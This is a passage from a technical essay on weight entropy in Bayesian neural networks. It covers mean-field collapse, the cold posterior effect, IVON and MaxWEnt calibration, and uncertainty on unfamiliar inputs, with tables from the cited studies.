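The richest family can reach the lowest free energy, yet it predicted worst on all six datasets. Part of the reason may be that Trippe and Turner couldn't use a trick for reducing gradient noise with that family. The gap between the first two columns is small except on the yacht data, so the table is weak evidence that fixed noise beats learned widths, but it does show that a lower free energy needn't mean better predictions. Trippe and Turner suspect that the ease of compressing variational networks is another symptom of the same problem. Blundell and colleagues had removed 98% of the weights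 from one MNIST network, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

Making the network wider makes things worse. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that with an odd activation function such as tanh, where f(−z) = −f(z), and Gaussian noise on the answers, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The exact posterior of the same network does not do this. The argument has three steps:

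1. For one hidden layer of M units and an input of ordinary size, the mean output can differ from the prior's mean by at most about 0.94 × KL/√M.
2. The best q must have a free energy at least as low as the prior's. This limits its KL divergence to a constant that depends on the data but not on M.
3. So the mean output tends to the prior's mean as M grows. The variance does something similar, and once the network fits no better than the prior, it isn't worth paying any KL at all.

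With a KL divergence of 50 nats, the limit on the mean prediction is about 1.5 for 1,000 units and 0.05 for a million. In practice, mean predictions fell close to zero at smaller widths than this limit implies. With two training points at −1 and +1, networks wider than about 1,000 units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary image networks, because it requires the width to be enormous compared with the data. With one hidden layer, the width M must grow faster than n², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion. The theorem also fails for ReLU, since Coker and colleagues construct a data set that a very wide mean-field ReLU network can fit. Still, in all their experiments, the fit got worse as the network got wider, both with ReLU and with the activations the theorem covers.

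Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, trace the collapse to symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has 50! equivalent arrangements. A Gaussian q around one arrangement makes the same predictions as a mixture of Gaussians around all of them. But if the copies don't overlap, the mixture has log 50! ≈ 148 nats more entropy, and its KL divergence from the prior is lower by the same amount. The single Gaussian therefore has a 148-nat penalty that doesn't improve its predictions. This penalty disappears only when the copies coincide, as they do when q equals the prior.

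Kurle and colleagues calculate this "invariance gap" exactly for a model that predicts the average of K weights, where raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the prediction. Suppose K is 1,000 and there are ten observations, all equal to 1, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior that gives the average a variance of 1. An independent Gaussian that makes the right predictions has a gap of 744 nats, but fitting the data perfectly could gain at most 10, so the objective favours collapse. Without the gap in the objective, the same Gaussian would do fine, but nobody in this line of work had an efficient way to calculate the gap for a real network.

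### Colder than Bayes

All this concerns distributions that are too simple. One might expect a more faithful sample from the posterior to predict well at the Bayesian temperature, and Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it didn't. Papers on the subject usually measure temperature relative to the Bayesian value, so let τ = nT. Bayes's posterior has τ = 1, and anything below that is a "cold posterior". Wenzel and colleagues sampled from

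exp(−[nL(w) − log p₀(w)]/τ)

which minimises the average of the bracket minus τ·H(q). Lowering τ therefore reduces the weight on entropy and leaves the loss and the prior as they were.

They used a form of Langevin dynamics, which takes the same kind of noisy gradient steps as Entropy-SGD's inner loop. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 passes through the data. After a warm-up, the step size repeatedly went from large to small. They saved the network at the end of each of the 27 cycles and averaged the saved networks' predictions. They did the same with a text network that judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. The prior on each weight was a Gaussian with variance 1.

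At τ = 1, the averaged image networks did worse than a single network trained with SGD, which classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once τ was below 0.1. At τ = 0.0001, both were still better than at τ = 1 and better than with SGD. For the film reviews, the best range of τ was about 0.01 to 0.2.

Setting τ to 0.0001 amounts to counting each image 10,000 times and narrowing the prior to match. This makes the distribution a hundred times narrower in every well-determined direction, which removes 4.6 nats of entropy from each. In the opening example, it would cut the excess loss from 10 nats to 0.001. In a further test with fully connected networks, the best temperature was lower for deeper and wider networks, as the T/2 arithmetic would suggest.

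Wenzel and colleagues also noticed that others had been cooling their posteriors without drawing attention to it. Variational papers had multiplied the KL term by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and one sampling paper had used a temperature of 1/√n because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at τ = 1. A similar pattern appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks that learn to play MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, at five temperatures with 50 random seeds each, and scores were higher at lower temperatures.

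If the model is right and the calculation exact, no other temperature should predict better on average. So either the model is wrong or the calculation is inexact.

### Inaccurate sampling

Wenzel and colleagues first suspected their sampler. To test it, they generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that τ = 1 had to be the best temperature on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower and more exact method, gave that result. HMC treats the weights as a particle sliding over the loss surface, then accepts or rejects the point where the particle ends up, which corrects for errors along the way. In the real image network, changing the batch size from 32 to 256 didn't remove the cold effect. The team also estimated that even an infinite number of networks drawn at τ = 1 would have a test NLL of 0.341, worse than the cold ones.

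The check against HMC used networks with ten units per layer. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the same text network as Wenzel and colleagues and on close variants of their image network. They used 512 specialised chips and computed every gradient on the whole training set. A single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the data. This is too much computation for training a product, but it probably gives the best picture so far of the posterior of a network of this kind.

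They found little sign of a cold posterior effect. At τ = 1 the averaged networks performed close to their best, and they beat both standard training and ensembles of separately trained networks. Independent sampling runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for the reviews, but some individual weights clearly hadn't settled into a common distribution.

### Flipped and shifted images

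Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the earlier result to data augmentation, a standard way to improve image classifiers. Wenzel and colleagues had randomly flipped their images and shifted them by up to four pixels, which Izmailov and colleagues had not done. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), repeating the 2020 image experiment without augmentation eliminated the cold effect.

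Data augmentation makes it unclear how many examples there are. The usual code counts 50,000 images, although the network sees up to 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of each. Together, those versions carry more information than one image but much less than 162 independent ones. Counting them as one image makes the likelihood too weak, and cooling strengthens it again. But even 162 independent versions would only justify lowering τ to about 0.006.

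*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) used a proper likelihood for augmented data, and the cold posterior effect remained, so undercounting doesn't fully explain it. Augmentation slightly weakened the effect in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022). Wenzel and colleagues' text network did best at a low temperature without any augmentation, so augmentation can't be the explanation there.

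### Labels cleaner than the model expects

Benchmark labels may be more reliable than the likelihood assumes. Suppose that a data set keeps an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If a network predicts that each person would say "cat" with probability 0.9, the likelihood of the agreed label should be 0.9³ = 0.73. The usual likelihood is 0.9, as if only one person had labelled the image. Cubing the likelihood is the same as setting its temperature to 1/3.

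Laurence Aitchison proposed this explanation in 2021. The radio galaxy paper reports that he could reduce the cold effect on highly curated data such as CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the training labels, as one would expect if the labels had been too clean.

In regression the right temperature is proportional to the noise variance, so a researcher who assumes four times too much noise can correct the likelihood exactly by cooling it to 1/4. In classification, cooling the likelihood to 1/2 squares the probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. These don't add up to one, and the shortfall depends on the weights. For this reason Wenzel and colleagues rejected a claim that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) avoids this problem by letting both the prior and the likelihood change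 with the temperature, so tuning τ amounts to choosing among Bayesian models.

The same work proves that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting. Cooling always lowers the average training loss, so if it also improves predictions, the distribution at τ = 1 must have fitted the data too loosely. The proof doesn't establish whether the likelihood or the prior causes the underfitting.

### Poor priors

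Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew ResNet-20 networks from this prior, each network put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing data. However, the effect persisted at every prior variance they tried, so removing it would require a different kind of prior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* looks for one that directly improves the fit to the training data.

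Other evidence on priors is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that performance at τ = 1 hardly depended on the prior's width and was similar for three prior shapes. Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, link the cold posterior effect strongly to the prior. They also produced it separately with artificial curation, with augmentation and with a bad prior, and concluded that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to cause it. They doubt that cold posteriors in real applications have a single cause or a simple fix, and I see no reason to disagree.

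### A badly shaped weight distribution

Mean-field methods can also benefit from a temperature below 1 even when the model is perfect. If an independent Gaussian is too wide where the data lie, shrinking it brings its predictions closer to the exact posterior's. Odgers and colleagues demonstrated this with the right likelihood, the right prior and no augmentation. In the 1,024-weight regression above, the τ that gives familiar inputs the right variance is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011.

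Networks trained with IVON, the optimiser that learns a mean-field Gaussian, showed hints of the same effect. On data from a sine curve, the predictions of a network 512 units wide were noticeably less certain in the training region than those of a network 16 units wide.

Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximations, varying τ from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ without data augmentation. Bayes by Backprop and IVON had a pronounced cold effect. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the loss around a trained network, also had one on some measures. Temperature had almost no effect on ensembles whose members repel each other in weight space, and a slight effect on ensembles whose members repel each other's predictions.

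All seven methods used the same data and likelihood, so a fault in the model alone is unlikely to explain why they differ. But the ensembles' insensitivity to τ doesn't prove that the model is sound. A handful of networks can't spread out over millions of dimensions the way the posterior does, so entropy may never worsen their fit as it does for a wide Gaussian at τ = 1. The ensembles might be insensitive only because they were cold at every τ.

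### Choosing the temperature

The Bayesian value T = 1/n is the right weight for entropy if the likelihood, the prior and the family of distributions are all right. For a large network with independent Gaussian weights, at least the family is usually wrong, so a lower temperature will probably be needed. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the approximation method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then considering simple changes to the prior.

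The effect of cooling depends on which terms are cooled. Many variational methods multiply the whole KL term by a number below 1, which weakens both the prior's influence on the means and the reward for entropy. Wenzel and colleagues reduced only the entropy term. Odgers and colleagues found that this leaves the means unchanged in the linear regression they analysed. They prefer this version to correct for a badly shaped q, but if the problem is the likelihood, they would cool only that term.

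A validation set is much better at revealing a temperature that is too high, which quickly raises the NLL, than one that is too low. As τ goes to zero, the distribution shrinks to a single network, which on familiar inputs is often nearly as good as the best average. The validation NLL might be the same at τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.0001, for example, even though the colder distribution is ten times narrower in every well-determined direction. It would be sensible to take the warmest temperature whose score is within the noise of the best. MaxWEnt's stopping rule does roughly this, allowing a slightly worse fit on familiar data to gain entropy.

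The score used for tuning matters too. Cheng and colleagues chose their learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, and blamed this for a spike in the NLL of their Laplace approximation. Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so it is a poor guide to how wide a weight distribution should be.

A good validation score at τ = 0.1 also doesn't show why that value works. It could be compensating for augmented images, clean labels or independent weights, and changing any of these could move the best value. The problem may also disappear as data accumulate. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that tempering has no influence on predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample, but networks with more weights than examples may be far from meeting those conditions.

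The most serious limitation is that validation data usually come from the same source as the training data. The table uses the earlier regression, where all the training inputs had equal features. The unfamiliar input is at right angles to them, so the data give the model no information about it and the exact variance stays at 1.

| Number of weights | Mean-field variance at τ = 1 | Best τ for familiar inputs (exact variance 0.01) | Best τ for the unfamiliar input (exact variance 1) |
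|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 0.912 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

In both rows the best temperature for the unfamiliar input is 100 times the best for familiar inputs. Odgers and colleagues saw the same ordering on real regression data with 500 fixed features, where they could calculate the exact posterior. The best τ was below 1 for familiar inputs and always higher for unfamiliar ones, often above 1. Tuning the temperature on familiar data therefore tends to give a weight distribution that is too narrow for unfamiliar inputs.

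## What does weight entropy do to calibration and to uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from a weight distribution usually lowers confidence. On familiar inputs, this corrects an overconfident model but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident. On unfamiliar inputs, large disagreement among the networks can serve as a warning. MaxWEnt, which learns how much noise each weight of a trained network can tolerate, gives some of the best warnings so far, but its unclipped predictions on familiar inputs are worse.

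### How averaging lowers confidence

A two-class classifier converts a score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 3 gives 0.95. Suppose two networks drawn from q give the same image scores of 0 and 6. The average score is still 3, but the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.998, which average to 0.75. The curve flattens near 1, so raising the score from 3 to 6 adds much less probability than lowering it from 3 to 0 removes.

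Whether 75% is a better answer than 95% depends on how often the label is right.

| Label is right | Confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 95%, one network | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% of the time | 75%, averaged | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 95% of the time | 95%, one network | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 95% of the time | 75%, averaged | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With more classes, the averaged prediction still can't be more confident than the individual networks are on average, because averaging networks that favour different labels spreads probability across those labels. But the averaged prediction is often more accurate than the individual networks, so averaging networks that are already calibrated tends to produce an underconfident model.

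Shen and colleagues found that averaging well-calibrated models can make calibration worse, using CIFAR-10 and IVON, their optimiser for mean-field Gaussians. A deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014, compared with 0.040 for a single network trained with SGD. But averaging five IVON models, each with an ECE of 0.008, raised the ECE to 0.029. Each model was about 92.7% accurate and about as confident. Averaging raised accuracy to 94.4% but could hardly raise confidence, so the average was underconfident. Its predictions were still better by negative log-likelihood, which fell from 0.219 to 0.179.

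### Calibration in larger networks

IVON gives each weight a Gaussian with standard deviation

s = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where λ is usually the number of training examples, h is an estimate of how sharply the training loss curves along that weight, and δ is the strength of weight decay. This is the Gibbs width at T = 1/n, with weight decay acting as the prior. With λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002, a weight along which the loss is flat gets s = 0.32, and one with h = 0.1 gets s = 0.014.

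Estimating h takes almost no extra computation. At each step, IVON draws a set of weights from q and calculates the gradient there. If the slope along a weight tends to be positive when the weight lands above its mean and negative when it lands below, the loss curves upwards along that weight. IVON therefore estimates h by multiplying the slope by the weight's distance from its mean, dividing by s², and keeping a running average. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input.

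The table gives the ECE of image classifiers that Shen and colleagues trained. TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 are smaller sets of labelled photographs, with 200 and 100 classes.

| Data set and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights only | IVON, average of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
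| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |

The last two columns come from the same training runs, so the difference between them is entirely due to drawing weights from q. Sampling cut the ECE by a factor of four to eight in three of the five rows, but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. With ResNet-18, the mean weights alone were worse calibrated than a network trained with SGD.

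These results show that a weight distribution of roughly the Bayesian width can correct overconfidence, but not that weight entropy is the only way. On CIFAR-10, averaging predictions made with dropout left on gave the same ECE as IVON, 0.008, though accuracy was lower, at 91.9% against 92.7%. Bayes by Backprop, which also learns a Gaussian for every weight, had an ECE of 0.053, worse than SGD.

The gains on unfamiliar images were smaller. Shen and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of their CIFAR-10 classifiers could separate photographs of house numbers and flowers from ordinary test images. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. SGD reached 86.7% on house numbers and 86.3% on flowers. IVON reached 89.2% and 89.0%, about the same as two other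 methods that average over weights.

### Fine-tuned language models

Language models fine-tuned on small data sets are often badly overconfident. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* reports a test on Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion weights), fine-tuned separately on six sets of multiple-choice and yes–no questions. The averages were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
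| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, average of 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |

BLoB is a version of Bayes by Backprop for fine-tuning. The AdamW models were right 80% of the time, and if they were overconfident throughout, their confidence averaged about 98%. IVON had the best accuracy, but the two other Bayesian methods were better calibrated, so there is still some trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In the IVON models, the researchers also set the 10% of fine-tuned weights with the largest variances to zero after training. They found that this alone improved calibration considerably, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weight distribution.

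Models fine-tuned on one set of science questions were then tested on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. Accuracy was about 42% with either optimiser, but the ECE was 0.342 with AdamW and 0.120 with IVON. Most of that improvement didn't depend on drawing weights at prediction time. The mean weights alone had an ECE of 0.131, and dividing the variance of every weight by ten gave an ECE of 0.119. The noise during training, or the removal of the most uncertain weights, seems to have mattered more here than the spread of the final networks.

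### MaxWEnt on unfamiliar data

MaxWEnt allows much wider weight distributions than IVON because de Mathelin and colleagues designed it mainly for inputs the training data did not cover.

Their main test used eight regression data sets, on subjects such as concrete strength, wine quality and power-plant output. They ordered the examples along the direction in which the inputs vary most. To test extrapolation, they trained on the middle half and treated the two ends as unfamiliar. To test interpolation, they did the reverse. The uncertainty score was the variance of the predictions. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the 13 methods.

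| Method | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| Ensemble of five with a repulsive force | 77.6 | 69.3 |
| Five Bayesian networks | 81.4 | 59.2 |
| MaxWEnt, one network | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| MaxWEnt, five networks | 85.9 | 71.4 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks | 92.7 | 87.3 |

The SVD version, which adds noise along the uncorrelated combinations of neurons in each layer, accounted for most of MaxWEnt's advantage. The best rival was 11.3 points behind it in extrapolation and 18 points behind in interpolation. With independent noise and a single network, MaxWEnt was unremarkable in extrapolation and one of the worst methods in interpolation. In some tests, deep ensembles were usually less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. On the wine data, for example, their AUROC in extrapolation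 was 38.8, compared with 88.4 for MaxWEnt-SVD with five networks.

De Mathelin and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but a lead this large across eight data sets is unlikely to be luck. A bigger concern is that they chose the settings of most rival methods by validation NLL, which favours narrow weight distributions, whereas MaxWEnt's stopping rule is designed to allow a worse validation loss. Part of the lead may therefore come from the tuning target rather than the entropy term. A Bayesian network also allowed a worse NLL might have come closer to MaxWEnt's results.

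The second test was counting vehicles in traffic camera images. The team trained on five cameras and treated five others as unfamiliar, with about 20,000 images in each group. They set the threshold for flagging an image as unfamiliar so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images that also passed. This false positive rate would be 95% for a random score.

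| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | Best rival | MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 98.3% | 95.6% | 15.3% |
| Large vehicle blocking the view | 82.0% | 78.0% | 53.5% |
| Later in the day, with rain on the lens | 79.7% | 73.4% | 59.8% |

On new cameras, the other methods were no better than chance, and MaxWEnt with independent noise was not much better, at 93.6% with five networks. When de Mathelin and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy reward, the distributions with higher entropy were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images, which supports their use of weight entropy as a guide.

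Whether a warning is useful depends on the task, however. When a bus hides half the road, nobody can count all the vehicles, so high uncertainty is clearly right. But the team point out that a user might want the network to count accurately on images from a new camera. If it does, flagging most of those images is a nuisance.

### Images and a borrowed name

Classification makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect because networks with very different scores can give nearly identical probabilities. Scores of 10 and 30, for example, both give a probability of almost exactly 1. In a small two-class problem, de Mathelin and colleagues found that deep ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. MaxWEnt's uncertainty extended further, but not fully into the regions far behind the training points.

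MaxWEnt was also tested on OpenOOD, a benchmark that compares more than 30 methods on image classifiers. Some of its tests hold out whole classes during training, and others use images from different data sets, either similar to the training images or very different from them. A single MaxWEnt network ranked third on held-out classes, second on similar images and eighth on very different ones. An ensemble of five MaxWEnt networks ranked first, first and third, with an AUROC about two points higher than the single network's. On held-out classes and similar images, the two harder tests, the single network nearly matched a deep ensemble, which requires training five networks from scratch. The comparison left out methods that use unfamiliar images during training, because MaxWEnt doesn't use any.

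*Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification* (Bala, Chauhan and Sethi, 2026) adapts the idea using a different entropy. The method freezes an image classifier and trains a small additional network on features from several of its layers. Each layer gets a share p of the total influence, and training rewards the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p. With four layers, this entropy is largest, at 1.39 nats, when every share is a quarter. This stops the additional network from relying on one layer, but the method has no distribution over networks to sample from.

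Bala and colleagues' classifier for breast-tissue images became better at spotting unfamiliar images. With one of their uncertainty scores, the AUROC was 95% for skin lesions and 67% for a second breast-tissue collection, up from 87% and 53% for their earlier model without the entropy reward. Results on ordinary photographs were mixed. None of this is evidence about weight entropy. It also doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated, because Bala and colleagues reported neither ECE nor NLL.

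### What happens on familiar inputs

Wider weight distributions made MaxWEnt's predictions on familiar data worse. The table gives averages over the eight regression data sets in the extrapolation setting, using test examples from the same range as the training data. The intervals should contain 95% of the true answers, and their width is relative to the deep ensemble's. The ECE is a regression version that compares predicted spread with actual error. NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

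| Method | NLL | ECE | Answers inside the interval | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | −0.69 | 0.37 | 61% | 1.00 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks | −0.04 | 0.39 | 82% | over 50 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks, clipped | −0.71 | 0.35 | 64% | 1.12 |

The deep ensemble was badly overconfident, so widening its intervals should have helped. MaxWEnt did bring coverage closer to 95%, but its intervals were far too wide on average. If every interval had become 50 times as wide, nearly all of them would have contained the answer, so a minority of inputs or data sets probably had enormous intervals that raised the average. The ECE hardly changed, perhaps because some intervals were still too narrow while others were far too wide.

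Clipping limits how far the noise can move a weight when drawing networks for prediction, and it requires no further training. De Mathelin and colleagues chose the limit for each data set by validation NLL, among values from zero, which removes the noise, to infinity, which leaves it unchanged. With a limit of zero, the five networks are a deep ensemble, so clipping was unlikely to do much worse than one. Its NLL of −0.71, against −0.69 for the deep ensemble, suggests that the small amount of noise left added little.

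They recommend using the unclipped networks to decide whether an input is familiar and, if it is, the clipped ones to predict the answer. This takes two sets of network runs for every input. They don't recommend MaxWEnt for improving test accuracy.

Clipping also lets users express what they know about the task. In the one-dimensional regression, MaxWEnt-SVD's uncertainty became huge almost as soon as the input left the training range. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that this is correct if nothing rules out functions that change abruptly. A user who knows the true function is smooth can clip the noise to get intervals that widen gradually.

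### Can outcomes score ignorance?

De Mathelin and colleagues argue that NLL, ECE and coverage are poor measures of epistemic uncertainty, because all three compare a prediction with the one true answer, while epistemic uncertainty concerns all the answers consistent with the training data. In the toy network whose input x₂ was always zero in training, the data provide no evidence about w₂. If the true value happens to be close to 0, a method that fixes w₂ at 0 will score better than one that spreads w₂ widely, but only by luck.

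A single outcome is a poor test of whether the confident method was just lucky, so the methods should be compared on many unfamiliar inputs. If w₂ is often far from 0, the confident method will sometimes be badly wrong, and its average NLL will be very high. If w₂ is nearly always close to 0 in the tasks that people meet, the confident method was using a real regularity that the wide distribution ignored.

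The best-known example for MaxWEnt is less convincing than it looks, because the recorded answer was wrong. At about 5.30 one afternoon, raindrops on a traffic camera hid many cars, and the human annotator counted only the visible ones. The deep ensemble was confident and nearly matched the annotator's count, while MaxWEnt's intervals widened as the picture got worse. NLL would therefore have favoured the deep ensemble, although nobody could have known how many cars were there. With the true number of cars as the label, NLL would have penalised the deep ensemble heavily for being confidently wrong.

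De Mathelin and colleagues prefer to score uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. AUROC, which measures this, depends only on the order of the scores. If a method's uncertainty is 1 and 2 on two familiar inputs and 3 and 4 on two unfamiliar ones, its AUROC is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the last two scores were 3,000 and 4,000. Using AUROC also assumes that the network should be less certain about every unfamiliar input, including an image from a new camera on which its counts are accurate.

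Their stronger point is that test data from the training source can't settle the question, because with plenty of data the noise in the answers is much larger than the epistemic uncertainty there. This is a reason to collect answers for unfamiliar inputs and score the predictions on those. The regression data sets allow this because they include answers for the inputs held out as unfamiliar. Until a method passes such a test, a high AUROC supports using its uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs, but not assuming that its 95% intervals contain the answer 95% of the time.

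Brito (2026), in *Direct Learning of Calibration-Aware Uncertainty for Neural PDE Surrogates*, trains neural networks to stand in for slow simulations of physical systems. He fits the weights on one part of the data and the amount of noise on another, so the noise grows only if it improves predictions on examples that the weights haven't fitted. In most of his networks, the noise multiplies the activations of hidden neurons, and there is no weight distribution or prior.

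Brito varied the fraction of each system that the network could observe. The learned noise increased when the network observed less and decreased when it had more training examples. The network's ECE was lower than that of dropout and of a three-network ensemble at all four fractions. At 40%, for example, it was 0.030, against 0.112 for both of the others. Its NLL was the best of the three at only two of the four fractions. Brito didn't tune the dropout rate, and the held-out examples came from the same source as the training data. This approach has the opposite weakness to MaxWEnt's, because its uncertainty fits the outcomes on familiar data but nothing in the training adjusts it for unfamiliar inputs.

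### When the average predicts worse than one network

A wide weight distribution can make predictions on unfamiliar inputs worse as well as less certain. Izmailov and colleagues found this when they tested their carefully sampled posterior on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An average of 720 networks had beaten standard training on clean images, but on corrupted ones it usually had worse accuracy and NLL than a single network trained with SGD. In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), they found that smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also not robust to corrupted images or to images from a different source. Both are examples of covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for any given input doesn't.

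The toy network suggests how this can happen. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them, and the posterior over those weights is as wide as the prior. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the test images have noise of size 0.5 in 100 of these pixels. Each neuron in the first layer then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5, which can easily be larger than the signal from the digit. In a single network trained with weight decay, those weights shrink to nearly zero because nothing opposes the decay, so the noise has almost no effect.

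The spread in w₂ that makes an unfamiliar image detectable also makes the predicted digit less reliable. Keeping w₂ wide suits a user who wants to be warned about strange images, while setting it to zero suits one who wants the right digit despite a dirty scanner. Choosing between them takes extra knowledge about the task, like knowing about the lead weight hidden in the die.

A colder posterior narrows the unhelpful spread. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues lowered the temperature τ from 1, the Bayesian value, to 0.001, and the averaged prediction then did about as well as SGD. Changing the width of the prior did not close the gap with SGD. MaxWEnt should be less exposed to this problem if the user keeps the trained network's prediction. Its noise is centred on the trained weights, so in a linear model it adds variance without changing the average prediction.

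### Rewarding uncertain answers directly

Someone who only wants less confident predictions can add an entropy term for the network's outputs and keep a single set of weights. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, used the training loss

−log p(y|x) − β·H(p(·|x))

where p(y|x) is the probability of the right label, H is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities for that input, and β sets the strength of the reward. The entropy equals log K minus the KL divergence from the prediction to a uniform distribution over the K classes. Reversing the direction of that divergence gives label smoothing, a common technique that trains towards slightly blurred labels.

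The reward improved accuracy on several tasks but did not improve a translation system that already used dropout. On MNIST the error rate was 1.17%, compared with 1.28% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, adding the reward to dropout lowered the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%. On a text-prediction task, perplexity fell from 78.4 to 74.7.

Better accuracy doesn't imply better calibration. With ten classes, the loss on one training example is smallest when the probability p of the right label satisfies

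p·log(9p/(1 − p)) = 1/β

At β = 0.1, which Pereyra and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the minimum is at p = 0.9996, so the reward hardly limits confidence. At β = 1, which worked best on MNIST, it is at p = 0.48. A network that reached this minimum on every image would be right about 99% of the time with a confidence of 48%, so its ECE would be about 0.5. It could still rank the digits very well. Anyone using the method for calibration should therefore choose β by NLL or ECE rather than by accuracy.

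In *MaxEnt Loss*, Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024) apply Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to a network's outputs to improve calibration. They found that loss functions which calibrate a network on familiar data don't always do so when the data shift. Their loss function adds constraints based on statistics of the training data, instead of simply pushing every prediction towards uniform. They report better calibration under artificial and real shifts, without reducing accuracy.

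Output entropy and weight entropy measure different things. A reward for output entropy acts only on training inputs, so it doesn't require a network to be uncertain anywhere else. Output entropy also doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. If two networks both give an image a 0.5 probability of being a cat, the image may be blurred, and more training data might not help. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, with the same entropy of 0.693 nats, but the individual predictions have an entropy of only 0.056 nats each. The remaining 0.637 nats come from disagreement between the networks, which more data could resolve.

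*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls output entropy unreliable for detecting unfamiliar objects because an ambiguous but familiar scene can score just as high. Training on examples of unfamiliar objects makes it more reliable, but someone has to guess in advance what the car might encounter. MaxWEnt's score in the small two-class problem has the same flaw. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an input scores the same whether every sampled network predicts 50–50 or half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other.

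## Does weight entropy depend on how the network is written down?

The weight entropy H(q) depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Even in fixed coordinates, two networks that give the same output for every input can have weight distributions around them with very different entropies. Jaynes's remedy was to measure the spread of q relative to a reference distribution, but someone has to choose that reference. The choice has little effect on weights that the data determine, but it almost entirely determines the distribution of the other weights, which supply most of the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

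### From w to 2w, and from w to log w

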